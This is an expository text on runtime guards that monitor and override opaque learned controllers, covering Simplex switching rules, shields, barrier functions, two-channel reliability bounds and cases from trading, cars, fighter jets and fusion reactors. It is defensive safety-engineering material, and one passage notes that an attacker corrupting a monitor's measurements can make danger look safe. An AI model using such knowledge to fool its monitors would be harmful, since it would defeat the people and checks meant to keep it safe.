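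The recovery is harder to reconcile with Perrow's pessimism. A simple rule that paused trading for five seconds helped to stop a collapse in one of the world's most complicated systems. The tight coupling was partly a design choice that the exchange could reverse. In June the regulators approved longer halts for individual shares. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reported that a price swing of 10 per cent within five minutes would stop trading in that share for five minutes across all American markets. A five-second pause is long enough for programs to reset, but a person barely has time to notice that trading has stopped. Five minutes gives people time to look at what is happening and decide what to do.

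Markets can pause because leaving a share untraded for five minutes does no physical damage. A halt works less well when it stops only part of a linked system. IFM, an American institute for financial education, notes that the five-second pause would have broken the link between futures and share prices while it lasted. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but warned that it might be too short after major news.

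### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because it installed software incorrectly. Knight had put new code on only seven of the eight servers that handled certain orders. According to the regulator's account, quoted in *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure*, the eighth server still held an old, unused function, which the new type of order switched on. A 2005 code change had left this function unable to tell when an order was complete, so it kept sending more orders.

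The US stock market regulator, the SEC (2013), found that Knight sent over four million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. That is about 1,500 orders a second, and Knight's eventual loss was about $170,000 per second of trading. Courthouse News reports that by the end Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold short another $3.15 billion.

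Knight's staff had forty-five minutes, about a thousand times longer than a driver needs to take over a car, yet they did not stop the losses in time. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent 97 automatic emails mentioning an error, but these were not designed as alarms and nobody acted on them. According to the SEC's order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), staff then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made the old function run on those servers too. The staff had time to act but did not understand the fault, even though every line of the code was readable.

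Perrow distinguished accidents caused by unforeseen interactions from those caused by component failure. Knight's loss was mostly the second kind, and engineers could have prevented it by ordinary means. The SEC criticised Knight for having no check that compared the orders leaving the system with those entering it. Such a check can work without anyone diagnosing the fault. If it had halted trading within a minute, the loss at the average rate would have been about $10 million.

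### Whether guards add to the danger

Knight had no guard, and some guards worsened the flash crash. A protective function can also cause an accident on its own. The Boeing 737 MAX had an automatic function that pushed the nose down when the aircraft seemed to be pitching up too steeply. In both fatal crashes, a false sensor reading triggered it repeatedly. Bloomfield and Rushby want guards around every learned component in a critical system, but they also warn, citing Perrow, that complexity and coupling can cause failures.

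A simple calculation shows when a guard is worth adding. Let λ be the number of dangerous errors the controller makes per hour, and q the probability that the guard fails to stop one. Let s be the number of times per hour that the guard intervenes needlessly, and h the chance that a needless intervention causes an accident. The accident rate with the guard is then

λq + sh

Suppose a controller makes a dangerous error once in 100,000 hours, and each error causes an accident unless a guard intervenes. The guard misses one error in 1,000 and intervenes needlessly once in 1,000 hours. If one needless intervention in 100 causes an accident, the total accident rate is just over 10⁻⁵ per hour, about the same as without the guard. If only one in 100,000 does, the rate falls to 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, and the system is 500 times safer. Guards are therefore most useful where stopping is nearly harmless,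 as on a railway, and least useful where the system has no safe state, as in an aircraft.

The calculation leaves out the hardest part to estimate, which is interactions between guards, such as the simultaneous withdrawals in the flash crash. Even without these interactions, extra guards soon stop helping. In the favourable case, adding a second guard that is equally good and fully independent cuts the rate of missed errors from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹¹ but doubles needless interventions, so the total stays at about 2 × 10⁻⁸. Engineers would gain more by making the first guard's false alarms rarer or its interventions gentler.

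## Guards that override an opaque controller

Suppose a company wants to use a new sorting program that is fast but too complicated to verify. It can check every list the program returns before anyone uses it, and keep an old, slow program that engineers have proved correct. If a list is out of order or has lost an item, the old program sorts the original list instead. The combined system always sorts correctly, however unreliable the new program is.

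Checking a controller is harder because nobody can take back a bad command to a car or an aircraft, and the fallback may be unable to undo the effects once they are obvious. A guard therefore has to intervene while the fallback can still succeed, so engineers must work out in advance what the fallback can do.

### The Simplex architecture

Many guards for control systems follow the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. The opaque controller normally runs the system, and a simpler controller that engineers have verified serves as the fallback. The guard consists of a monitor, which reads the system's state many times a second, and the switching rule it applies to determine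 when the fallback takes over.

The switching rule depends on the recoverable region, the set of states from which the fallback can still keep the system safe. A car travelling at 15 metres a second, 10 metres from a stopped lorry, has not hit anything yet, but if its brakes slow it by 6 metres per second squared, it needs 18.75 metres to stop. It has already left the recoverable region, so a guard that intervenes now is too late. The rule has to trigger the transfer of control early enough that the car is still inside the region when the fallback takes over.

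If the margin is large enough, the system stays safe whatever the opaque controller does. Either the controller's commands keep the system away from the edge of the region, or the fallback takes over in time. This would hold even if the network issued random commands or was trained to crash the car. Engineers have to verify only the fallback and the switching rule. They can retrain the network without redoing the safety argument, as long as the car's brakes, engine and sensors stay the same.

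The tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) presents this separation as a way to deploy new controllers sooner, because methods for verifying a new kind of controller have historically arrived years or decades after the controller. Zheng and colleagues include a Simplex layer in their design for cars and drones that use large pretrained models, and propose setting its thresholds partly from failures found in testing.

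Finding the recoverable region is the hard part. For a braking car, one formula gives the region, but an aircraft's region depends on speed, height, attitude and more. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes two broad approaches. Engineers can calculate a switching condition beforehand, which leaves little to compute in flight but usually relies on looking only one control step ahead. Alternatively, the guard can check each proposed series of commands during operation. If that check runs out of time, the system follows a stored set of commands known to be safe.

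The computer may also be too busy to run a fallback at full speed. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) therefore proposes several fallbacks for one machine, each designed for a different interval between sensor readings, and a rule for switching among them.

### Acting in time

A guard has to detect the danger, decide to intervene and switch to the fallback within the time to harm:

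detection time + decision time + switching time < time to harm

The time to harm ends at the last moment the fallback can start and still succeed, so a slower recovery leaves less time for everything else.

For braking, it is easier to work with distances. If v is the car's speed, b its deceleration and τ the total delay before the brakes take hold, the guard must act while the distance to the obstacle is at least

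vτ + v² / 2b

The car is travelling at 15 metres a second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared after a delay of 0.3 seconds. It covers 4.5 metres before it starts to slow and another 18.75 metres while braking, so the guard must act with at least 23.25 metres left. If the guard acts with only 20 metres left, the car hits the lorry at about 22 kilometres an hour.

This calculation assumes that the car holds its speed during the delay. A guard that does not rely on the network must instead allow for the worst command the network could send. If the network could accelerate the car at 3 metres per second squared during those 0.3 seconds, the guard would need about 25.7 metres. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) states the general condition for learned controllers in mobile phone networks, which is that the system must still be inside the recoverable region after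 moving as far as it could during the whole delay.

Longer delays shrink the region in which the opaque controller may act. The table shows this for the same car, assuming it keeps a constant speed until the brakes engage. The 2.7-second delay is roughly the average time drivers took to resume control in experiments.

| Total delay | Distance at which the guard must act, at 15 m/s | Highest speed allowed 23.25 m from an obstacle |
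|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 20.25 m | 16.1 m/s |
| 0.3 s | 23.25 m | 15.0 m/s |
| 1 s | 33.75 m | 11.7 m/s |
| 2.7 s | 59.25 m | 7.1 m/s |

A slow guard can still be safe if the switching rule allows for the delay, but it may then override the network too often for the network to be worth using. In city traffic, a car that had to keep 59 metres clear ahead at 15 metres a second would brake constantly.

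Trying to avoid false alarms uses up the same margin. Suppose engineers make the guard wait for three consecutive readings, a tenth of a second apart, before it brakes. At 15 metres a second, the vehicle travels three metres during the extra 0.2 seconds. The guard must then start reacting three metres earlier, which brings back some of the needless interventions that the extra readings were meant to prevent.

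### Shields and barrier functions

Simplex replaces the opaque controller completely when it intervenes. Other guards correct individual commands.

A shield suits a controller that chooses from a short list, such as the five advisories in ACAS Xu. Before the system enters service, a program analyzes a simplified model of it and records which choices in each state would still allow it to avoid danger. During operation, the shield rejects any other choice the controller makes.

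A control barrier function suits continuous commands such as steering. The guard changes the network's command only as much as needed to satisfy the barrier condition h(next state) ≥ γ h(present state). For the lane-keeping car from the discussion of barrier certificates, h(x) = 1 − x² and γ = 0.1. If the car is 0.8 metres from the centre of its lane and wind could push it another 0.4 metres, the condition requires a correction of at least 0.22 metres. The guard would therefore leave a commanded correction of 0.5 metres unchanged but raise one of 0.1 metres to 0.22.

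Small corrections are less disruptive than an emergency stop, so they are less likely to cause an accident when the guard is wrong. However, *Context-dependent Runtime Construction* mentions chattering, in which the output jumps rapidly back and forth, as a drawback, and describes Simplex as better suited to real-time systems with little computing power.

### Guards that engineers can and cannot assure

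Bloomfield and Rushby call this general approach the dependability perspective, which means trusting learned components as little as possible and relying on simpler components around them. They contrast it with the trustworthiness perspective, where the aim is to justify confidence in the AI itself through careful training, fine-tuning, built-in guardrails and automated examination. An assurance case can take no, partial or full credit for the AI's good behaviour. Engineers developed methods very similar to the dependability perspective years ago for bought-in software of uncertain origin.

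Bloomfield and Rushby prefer guards because they think engineers cannot currently show that learned components are free of faults, and they regard proposals for guaranteed safe AI as speculative. Their judgement is convincing for perception but seems too sweeping for small networks with exact specifications, since verifiers can already prove useful properties of the ACAS Xu networks.

Whether a guard can justify the safety claim depends on the information it needs. Bloomfield and Rushby divide this information into a local model, which records where things are, and a domain model, which describes how they move. For a car, the domain model includes braking distances and tyre friction, and engineers can write it by hand. The local model includes every nearby pedestrian and vehicle, and today it usually comes from learned perception.

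An assuredly guarded system has guards that use no machine learning, either to perceive or to act. Bloomfield and Rushby's example is an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a geofence, a marked portion of airspace. A neural network may fly it, but a conventional navigation system checks its position and a conventional guidance system takes over if it strays. Designers can sometimes change a project to make such a guard possible. For instance, an autonomous shuttle bus that runs on its own fenced track does not have to recognise pedestrians.

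The guard on a self-driving car usually can't guarantee safety on ordinary streets, because it relies on learned perception for the distance to an obstacle. If the car fails to detect a pedestrian, the guard applies the braking formula as if the road were empty.

The table summarises several of the designs that Bloomfield and Rushby compare.

| What the guard relies on | Whether engineers can assure the system |
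|---|---|
| The same learned perception as the controller | No |
| Separate learned perception, with its own picture of the surroundings | No, unless something compares the two pictures |
| Several different learned perception systems, combined into one picture | Weakly |
| Conventional sensors and software | Yes, for hazards they can detect |
| Learned perception, with a conventional emergency guard behind it | Yes, for hazards the emergency guard can detect |

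A simple emergency brake that uses no machine learning would fit the fourth row, but it covers only part of the problem. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study that needed 37 categories to classify 5.9 million accidents involving human drivers. They also cite American Automobile Association tests in which existing emergency braking helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against sideways collisions at junctions.

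The design in the last row resembles that of a nuclear power station. A control system runs the plant efficiently, a limitation system steps in to keep it within a safe range, and a shutdown system stops it if both fail. Only the shutdown system has to meet the strictest target, but the limitation system makes shutdowns rare. In a car with the same three layers, the main network might recognise an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepare to drive over it. A conventional emergency guard would detect only an obstruction and brake hard. A second learned system, designed for caution, could change lanes before the emergency guard had to act.

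Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest using several emergency guards, each for a narrow set of conditions. A guard for dense traffic might use radar and brake hard, while one for motorways could look further ahead and slow the car gently. The car would then need a reliable way to detect which conditions apply, which they think may be simple enough to do without AI.

### The Uber crash of 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving software, was travelling at about 70 kilometres an hour. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the software had recorded.

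| Seconds before impact | Classification | Prediction and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between standing still and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
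| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the software recognises an emergency but holds back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; an alarm sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |

The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

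The sensors detected the woman early enough for the car to stop. A guard with a delay of 0.3 seconds could have stopped the car by acting about 1.8 seconds before impact, even if it braked at no more than 7 metres per second squared, the software's limit. By then the software had been detecting her for almost four seconds, but it did not predict that she would cross the car's path. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded its record of her earlier positions. It treated unknown objects as stationary and expected vehicles and bicycles to follow their lanes. Its design did not allow for pedestrians who crossed the road away from a crossing, and it never classified her as a pedestrian.

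A perfectly programmed braking guard that used these predictions would have failed too, because they did not place her in the car's lane until 1.5 seconds before impact. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times without exposing the problem.

The software's emergency response then made things worse. When it detected an emergency, it suppressed hard braking for one second while it checked the hazard or waited for the operator to act. Uber told investigators it added this pause because false alarms could cause extreme manoeuvres. The operator was the main protection during the pause, but the software did not alert her when the pause began, and she had been looking down at her phone until about a second before impact. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that could avoid the collision entirely. Full braking in effect from 1.2 seconds before impact would have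 cut the impact speed from about 63 to 28 kilometres an hour.

The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 16 kilometres an hour in the other three. Although the simulations assumed perfect sensors and Volvo had an interest in the result, they suggest that a separate guard with its own perception might well have saved her.

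### What a second channel adds

Engineers can estimate how much safer a guard makes a system by multiplying the controller's failure probability by the guard's, but only if the failures are independent. Butler and Finelli thought nobody could confirm this independence for separately written programs.

Suppose that 1 per cent of situations are foggy, and that two pedestrian detectors each miss 10 per cent of pedestrians in fog and none in clear weather. Each detector then fails in one situation in 1,000 overall. If their failures in fog are unrelated, both fail with probability

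0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁴

That is a hundred times the product of the two failure probabilities, 10⁻⁶, because when one detector fails, the situation is probably foggy, and the other is more likely to fail too. In general, the probability that both channels fail is the product of their separate failure probabilities plus a covariance, which assessors rarely know. The covariance measures how much the two channels tend to fail in the same situations.

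*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) identifies a case in which multiplication is justified. The work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station where either of two protection systems could shut the reactor down. The main system ran about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it had no faults. The second used hard-wired logic simple enough that assessors might reasonably believe it had no faults.

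Call the complicated system A and the simple one B. Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a random demand, and p_B the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. The argument has three steps:

- The reactor is in danger only if A and B both fail.
- If B is perfect, it never fails. The probability of danger is therefore at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect. This assumes, pessimistically, that an imperfect B fails every time A does.
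- B is either perfect or imperfect whatever the demand, so its imperfection tells an assessor nothing about whether A will fail this time. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied.

The result is

P(system fails on a demand) ≤ p_A × p_B

If the probability that A fails on a random demand (p_A) is 10⁻³ and the probability that B is imperfect (p_B) is 10⁻², the probability that both fail on a random demand is at most 10⁻⁵. This is useful for opaque controllers because A can be a black box, tested only from the outside. About 4,600 random demands without a failure are enough to show that p_A is below 10⁻³ with 99 per cent confidence. B needs different evidence, such as a precise specification, a proof that the software meets it, and tests without failures. A single failure in those tests would show that B is not perfect.

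In practice, assessors don't know p_A and p_B exactly, and one misunderstanding of the requirements could spoil both channels. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability C for causes common to both:

C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B

Here P_A and P_B are the assessors' estimates. With C at 10⁻⁵, the example gives about 2 × 10⁻⁵. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* repeats the calculation with a second channel ten times less likely to be imperfect, and the total falls only to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Further work on B would barely lower the total, because C now accounts for most of it. British nuclear guidance recommends that assessors never claim a value below 10⁻⁵ for common causes.

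Some later work avoids relying on C in this way. If assessors are 95 per cent confident that p_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90 per cent confident that p_B is below 10⁻⁴, they can be 85 per cent confident that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸, because the doubts of 5 and 10 per cent add up to 15 per cent. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, extends the approach to a second channel that is only "quasi-perfect".

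For a controller that runs continuously, Littlewood and Rushby replace the failure probability with a rate:

dangerous failures per hour ≤ M + F × P_B

F is the rate at which the controller breaks the safety limit, P_B is the probability that the guard is imperfect, and M is the rate of dangerous failures from parts the two share, such as sensors. If a network breaks the limit once in 100,000 hours and P_B is 1 in 1,000, the second term, F × P_B, is 10⁻⁸ per hour. Reaching the aviation figure of 10⁻⁹ would require M to be almost zero and P_B to be below 10⁻⁴, the lowest value Littlewood and Rushby suggest is credible. They report that aviation guidelines already allowed a level C channel with a level A monitor to serve as a level A system. On that reasoning, a network good enough for level C could perform a level A function if regulators accepted the monitor.

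None of this helps when both channels use learned perception, because a network that recognises pedestrians is certain to be imperfect. P_B is then 1, so the guard does not lower the bound. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that combining different perception systems generally improves reliability, but it is hard to show by how much in a particular car, since unusual scenes can defeat every system at once. They doubt that any test set included a pedestrian thrown under the wheels by another car, as happened in the Cruise accident in San Francisco.

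### What a guard needs in order to work

A guard can only enforce a limit that engineers have stated. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, tested a monitor on a pedestrian detector in a driving simulator. The monitor's rule required the detector to recognise any pedestrian within 30 metres with high confidence in at least 90 per cent of frames. In 100 runs with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector broke the rule 31 times without any sign of trouble, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures. In the other two, the detector confidently mistook the pedestrian for something else, such as a statue, which the rule did not cover. Engineers can add a rule for this kind of mistake, but only after someone has thought of it. Because the test produced only 31 failures, the monitor's true miss rate could be as high as about one in five.

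The guard's sensors must also be trustworthy. Even a geofence is useless if the navigation system reports the wrong position. Al-Eryani proves that an attacker who corrupts enough of a monitor's measurements can make a safe situation and a dangerous one look identical to the monitor. More computing power cannot fix this, so the guard needs some measurements that the attacker cannot influence.

The fallback also needs a safe state to put the system in. Stopping protects a robotaxi's passengers in many situations, but a stopped car can block a fire engine. San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents of robotaxis interfering with emergency crews. An aircraft's fallback has to fly the plane until it lands, so engineers must verify a controller much more capable than an emergency brake.

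Sometimes a danger appears too late for any guard to react in time. Suppose a child steps out from behind a parked van, 12 metres ahead of a car travelling at 15 metres a second. With a delay of 0.3 seconds and the same brakes as before, the car hits the child at about 42 kilometres an hour. To prevent this, the guard would have had to slow the car to about 37 kilometres an hour before the child appeared, in case someone was behind the van. A guard that slowed the car at every hidden spot would make it safer but make journeys much slower, so engineers would have to decide which hidden dangers are likely enough to slow down for.

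False alarms also have to be tolerable. Yang and Wang's monitor raised none in 100 ordinary runs, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.6 per cent, or one run in 28. A car that braked hard for no reason that often would be dangerous to follow. On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, a stall made the aircraft roll faster than 40 degrees a second. A monitor was designed to treat any roll that fast as a sign of faulty data, so it reset part of the electronics, which blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover.

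Measures to prevent false alarms can also suppress real ones. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate monitor could detect low fuel, but the warning system discarded its output unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably did this to avoid false alarms. They would instead have monitored how the fuel was distributed among the tanks. That check could have raised the alarm much earlier in the flight, and they expect it would rarely have caused false alarms.

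## Learned control in aircraft and fusion machines

Fighter jets carry a guard that overrides an untrusted controller and has already saved lives. The controller it overrides is the pilot.

### A guard against hitting the ground

Pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they have blacked out, become disoriented or fixated on a target. Such crashes account for 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024). The US Air Force's research laboratory, NASA and Lockheed Martin developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, to prevent them.

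Auto GCAS repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began to recover now, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. If the path comes too close to the ground, the software rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. This directly tests whether the aircraft is about to leave the recoverable region, and it needs no learned perception. Defence Blog notes that the pilot can override the system, but it needs no action from the pilot to work. A jet diving at 200 metres a second would fall 450 metres in the 2.25 seconds that drivers took, on average, to resume control in the most urgent experiments.

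Fighter pilots fly close to the ground on purpose, so if Auto GCAS pulled up too early, it would spoil their manoeuvres and they would probably switch it off. Air Combat Command, which runs the Air Force's fighter units, says the system should activate only when necessary to prevent a collision. It therefore acts late, which leaves little margin for error in the map or in the aircraft's estimated position.

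Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that a pilot from an allied country lost consciousness during a training manoeuvre and the automatic ground collision avoidance system rolled the aircraft upright. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* counts 12 saves involving 13 pilots. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014.

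These saves are good evidence that a simple guard can protect an aircraft from a controller whose behaviour nobody can fully predict, but they don't show how often the guard fails. The laboratory estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of F-16 deaths from ground collisions, so it would miss one in 50. Suppose a neural network flew the aircraft and steered it at the ground once in 100,000 hours. With the same guard, it would crash at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is 200 times the civil limit for a catastrophic failure. Fighters don't have to meet that limit, but an airliner with a learned controller would need a much better guard or a much better network.

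### Learned agents in a dogfight

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force has modified so that its computers can imitate other aircraft. DARPA (2023), the Pentagon's research agency, reported the first flights in which AI agents from four developers controlled it. Shield AI, one of the four, trains its agents by reinforcement learning. Its *Autonomy for the World* describes millions of simulated dogfights a day, in which the best agents face increasingly capable opponents. In September 2023 the X-62A flew mock dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human. FLYING reports that the AI followed all the training rules.

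A mistake could have killed the crews of both aircraft, and the Air Force used two safeguards against the agents' errors. The first is automatic "safety trips", which monitor more than 200 limits to keep the aircraft flying safely. Engineers proved this system in the late 1990s, and The Air Current reports that adding machine learning did not change it. The second is the safety pilots on board, who can disengage the AI independently. According to Edwards Air Force Base, where the flights took place, they never had to do so during the dogfights.

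The safety trips come close to the assuredly guarded system that Bloomfield and Rushby describe, since they use conventional software to check quantities that conventional sensors can measure. They work for limits on the aircraft's own flight. Avoiding another aircraft is harder and depends more on the safety pilots. Two fighters 600 metres apart, flying towards each other at 250 metres a second each, will meet in 1.2 seconds. A pilot who waited until they were that close to intervene would probably be too late, so the crew has to disengage the AI as soon as it starts to break the separation rules.

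The pilots never intervened, but this is weak evidence about the agents, because even a hundred flights without an intervention would be compatible with a true intervention rate of up to 3 per cent. The flights also do not amount to certification, because the X-62A is an experimental aircraft with test pilots in both seats. Civil aviation has started with much less ambitious functions, such as the altitude advice from the Collins Aerospace network.

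Edwards explains that the Air Force had long prohibited machine learning in flight because of high risk and the "lack of independent control". The X-62A already had independent control, so engineers could fly agents they could not verify.

### What happens in a plasma disruption

The plasma in a tokamak carries a large electric current, which helps create the magnetic field that confines it. In a disruption, this confinement fails, and much of the plasma's heat can reach the wall within milliseconds. The current then collapses, which induces currents in the surrounding metal and exerts large forces on it. Sometimes the collapse also accelerates a beam of electrons to nearly the speed of light, and the beam can melt part of the wall.

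The fusion reaction stops when the plasma cools, and the vessel contains very little fuel, so a disruption can't grow into a runaway reaction. The harm is mainly expensive damage and months of repairs, but that is enough to justify a machine protection system separate from the controller. A controller that has caused a fault, or has been misled by a faulty sensor, may also fail to stop it. ITER, the international tokamak under construction in France, has separate systems for ordinary control, for protecting the machine and for protecting people.

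### Learned control at TCV and DIII-D

*Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici et al., 2022) describes the first plasma run with a magnetic controller trained by reinforcement learning. The experiment used TCV, a research tokamak in Switzerland with a vessel 1.5 metres high. The controller is a neural network that reads about 90 magnetic and electrical measurements and sets the voltages of 19 coils, 10,000 times a second. Other processing takes up half of each cycle, so the network has 50 microseconds to compute the voltages.

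Speed matters because a tall, narrow plasma tends to drift up or down, and the further it drifts, the faster it moves. In the most demanding experiment, this instability grew at a rate of 1,400 per second, so any displacement would nearly triple every 0.7 milliseconds without correction. After five milliseconds it would be about a thousand times larger, so a plasma that started one millimetre off course would have hit the wall.

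The network held the plasma's shape to within about 0.8 centimetres on average in the basic test, well inside the target of 2 centimetres. It had learned entirely in simulation and needed no adjustment on the real machine. It could also produce unusual plasmas, including two separate ones in the same vessel. The team thinks conventional methods could probably have produced these too, but only with much more work.

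A conventional controller formed the plasma in each experiment and then handed control to the network. The network learned limits, such as the maximum coil current, because the simulation stopped with a large penalty whenever the network broke one. This training makes violations less likely but cannot rule them out, so it does not replace a guard. Degrave and colleagues do enforce the time limit before deployment, by compiling the network into code that is guaranteed to finish within 50 microseconds and testing the timing of every compiled version.

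In *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024) gave a network a slower task at DIII-D, which was to avoid tearing instabilities. In a tearing instability, magnetic field lines break and rejoin, forming islands through which heat escapes. These instabilities are the leading cause of disruptions. The network set only the total power of the heating beams and one feature of the plasma's shape. The existing control system calculated the coil currents and the power of each of the eight beams.

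To train the network, Seo and colleagues used a second network, which predicts the plasma's pressure and the likelihood T of a tearing instability 25 milliseconds ahead. The controller's score was

R = β if T < k, and R = k − T otherwise

where β is the predicted pressure, scaled to the strength of the magnetic field and the plasma current, and k is the risk the designers will accept. Below k, the controller gains by raising the pressure. Above k, it gains only by lowering the risk.

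All but one of the session's shots without this control ended in disruption, but only two of the shots with it did. One of those two used the most cautious version of the controller, with k = 0.2. The prediction network could have forecast the instability 300 milliseconds before the disruption, and the controller did call for less heating. But the beams were already at the minimum power that engineers had set to keep the plasma in its efficient state, and the controller's training had not included this limit. In the other shot, the machine lost control of the plasma current for reasons unrelated to the AI.

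The results are promising, but they come from few shots, and Seo and colleagues call the work a proof of concept. The cautious version's failure also shows a risk of putting conventional limits around a learned controller. The power limit and the command to reduce power were each sensible alone, but together they left no way to avoid the disruption. Engineers have to check the controller and its limits together, or train the network with the limits in place.

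More recent experiments often keep the learned part within an established system. The DIII-D network of Subbotin and colleagues runs inside the machine's existing plasma control system. On MAST Upgrade, a British tokamak, *Real-time virtual circuits for plasma shape control via neural network emulators* (2026) demonstrated networks that calculate virtual circuits. These are combinations of coil currents that change one feature of the plasma's shape while disturbing the others as little as possible. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (2026) uses learning to control the plasma's vertical position, where a slow or wrong response can send the plasma into the wall. The field is now active, and *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (2026) cites work on DIII-D and on four machines in China and South Korea.

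### A power plant that can tolerate few disruptions

Research tokamaks routinely survive disruptions, so they are good places to test controllers that nobody can verify. Larger machines will be less able to withstand them. ITER's plasma will carry up to 15 million amperes, compared with 2 million at DIII-D. Seo and colleagues warn that even a few disruptions could irreversibly damage the parts that face the plasma.

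If a power plant could tolerate one serious disruption in a year of 8,000 operating hours, the allowed rate would be about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, far looser than aviation's limits. Showing by testing alone, with 99 per cent confidence, that a controller meets this limit would still require it to run for about 37,000 hours, or more than four years, without a serious disruption. On a research machine with ten-second pulses, this would take 13 million pulses. Most of the evidence would have to come from simulation or from the plant itself.

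A guard would make safety depend less on the controller, but it would need a fallback and a way to recognise danger. Conventional sensors can measure a coil current or the plasma's position, but they can't directly measure how close the plasma is to a tearing instability, and calculating this from physics is too slow to do during a pulse. Seo and colleagues therefore used a learned predictor, which they describe as a black box. A guard that relied on such a predictor would have the same weakness as a car's emergency brake that relies on learned perception.

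The fallback is also risky. Operators normally end a pulse with a ramp-down, reducing the plasma's current and heating together while keeping it stable. The magnetic controller has to keep working throughout, much as an aircraft's fallback has to fly until landing. A hurried ramp-down can itself set off an instability. Wang, Pau and colleagues (2025), in *Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV*, used a model learned from data to design safer ramp-downs. If there is no time for a ramp-down, a machine can inject frozen pellets that make the plasma radiate its heat more evenly, which limits the damage but still ends in a disruption.

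The first test of these ideas at higher power may come from SPARC, a tokamak that the American company Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building in Massachusetts. Axios' *Google DeepMind partners with fusion startup* (October 2025) reported that the company expected to turn SPARC fully on in late 2026 or early 2027. In *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*, written for the company in August 2026, Shankland said that it had not yet produced net energy. Commonwealth Fusion Systems' *Google DeepMind and CFS take fusion to the next level* describes a plan to use AI first to find good settings within the machine's limits and then to guide SPARC's control system.

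A related project is less risky because engineers will have time to examine the AI's predictions before acting on them. *NVIDIA и DeepMind взялись за термояд. ИИ будет предсказывать плазму между запусками* (Antipov, 2026) describes a digital twin, a detailed simulation that will learn from each SPARC pulse and, between pulses, predict how the plasma will behave. The company's planned power plant, ARC, will have less room for experiments. It is expected to produce 400 megawatts of electricity and join the grid in the early 2030s, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

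ITER's controllers will also have to work with less information. Seo and colleagues checked that ITER's coils could produce the plasma shapes their network chose. But they expect ITER's sensors and actuators to differ from DIII-D's, and they think engineers will need controllers designed for more limited equipment.

### Fission reactors

Inserting a fission reactor's control rods stops the chain reaction quickly and reliably. American rules require designers to separate this protection from ordinary control, so that it still works if the control system fails. A learned controller can therefore adjust a reactor's power without having any role in shutting it down.

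Researchers tested this arrangement in 2026 on PUR-1, a small research reactor at Purdue University in Indiana. *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (2026) describes a core with 16 fuel elements and three control rods, cooled by the natural circulation of water. Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) reports that a reinforcement-learning model adjusted the reactor's power by moving an auxiliary rod. The laboratory's slides (2026) on a related project at PUR-1 show such a rod, with its own motor, beside the reactor's control rods. The reactor's safety systems kept "the final say".

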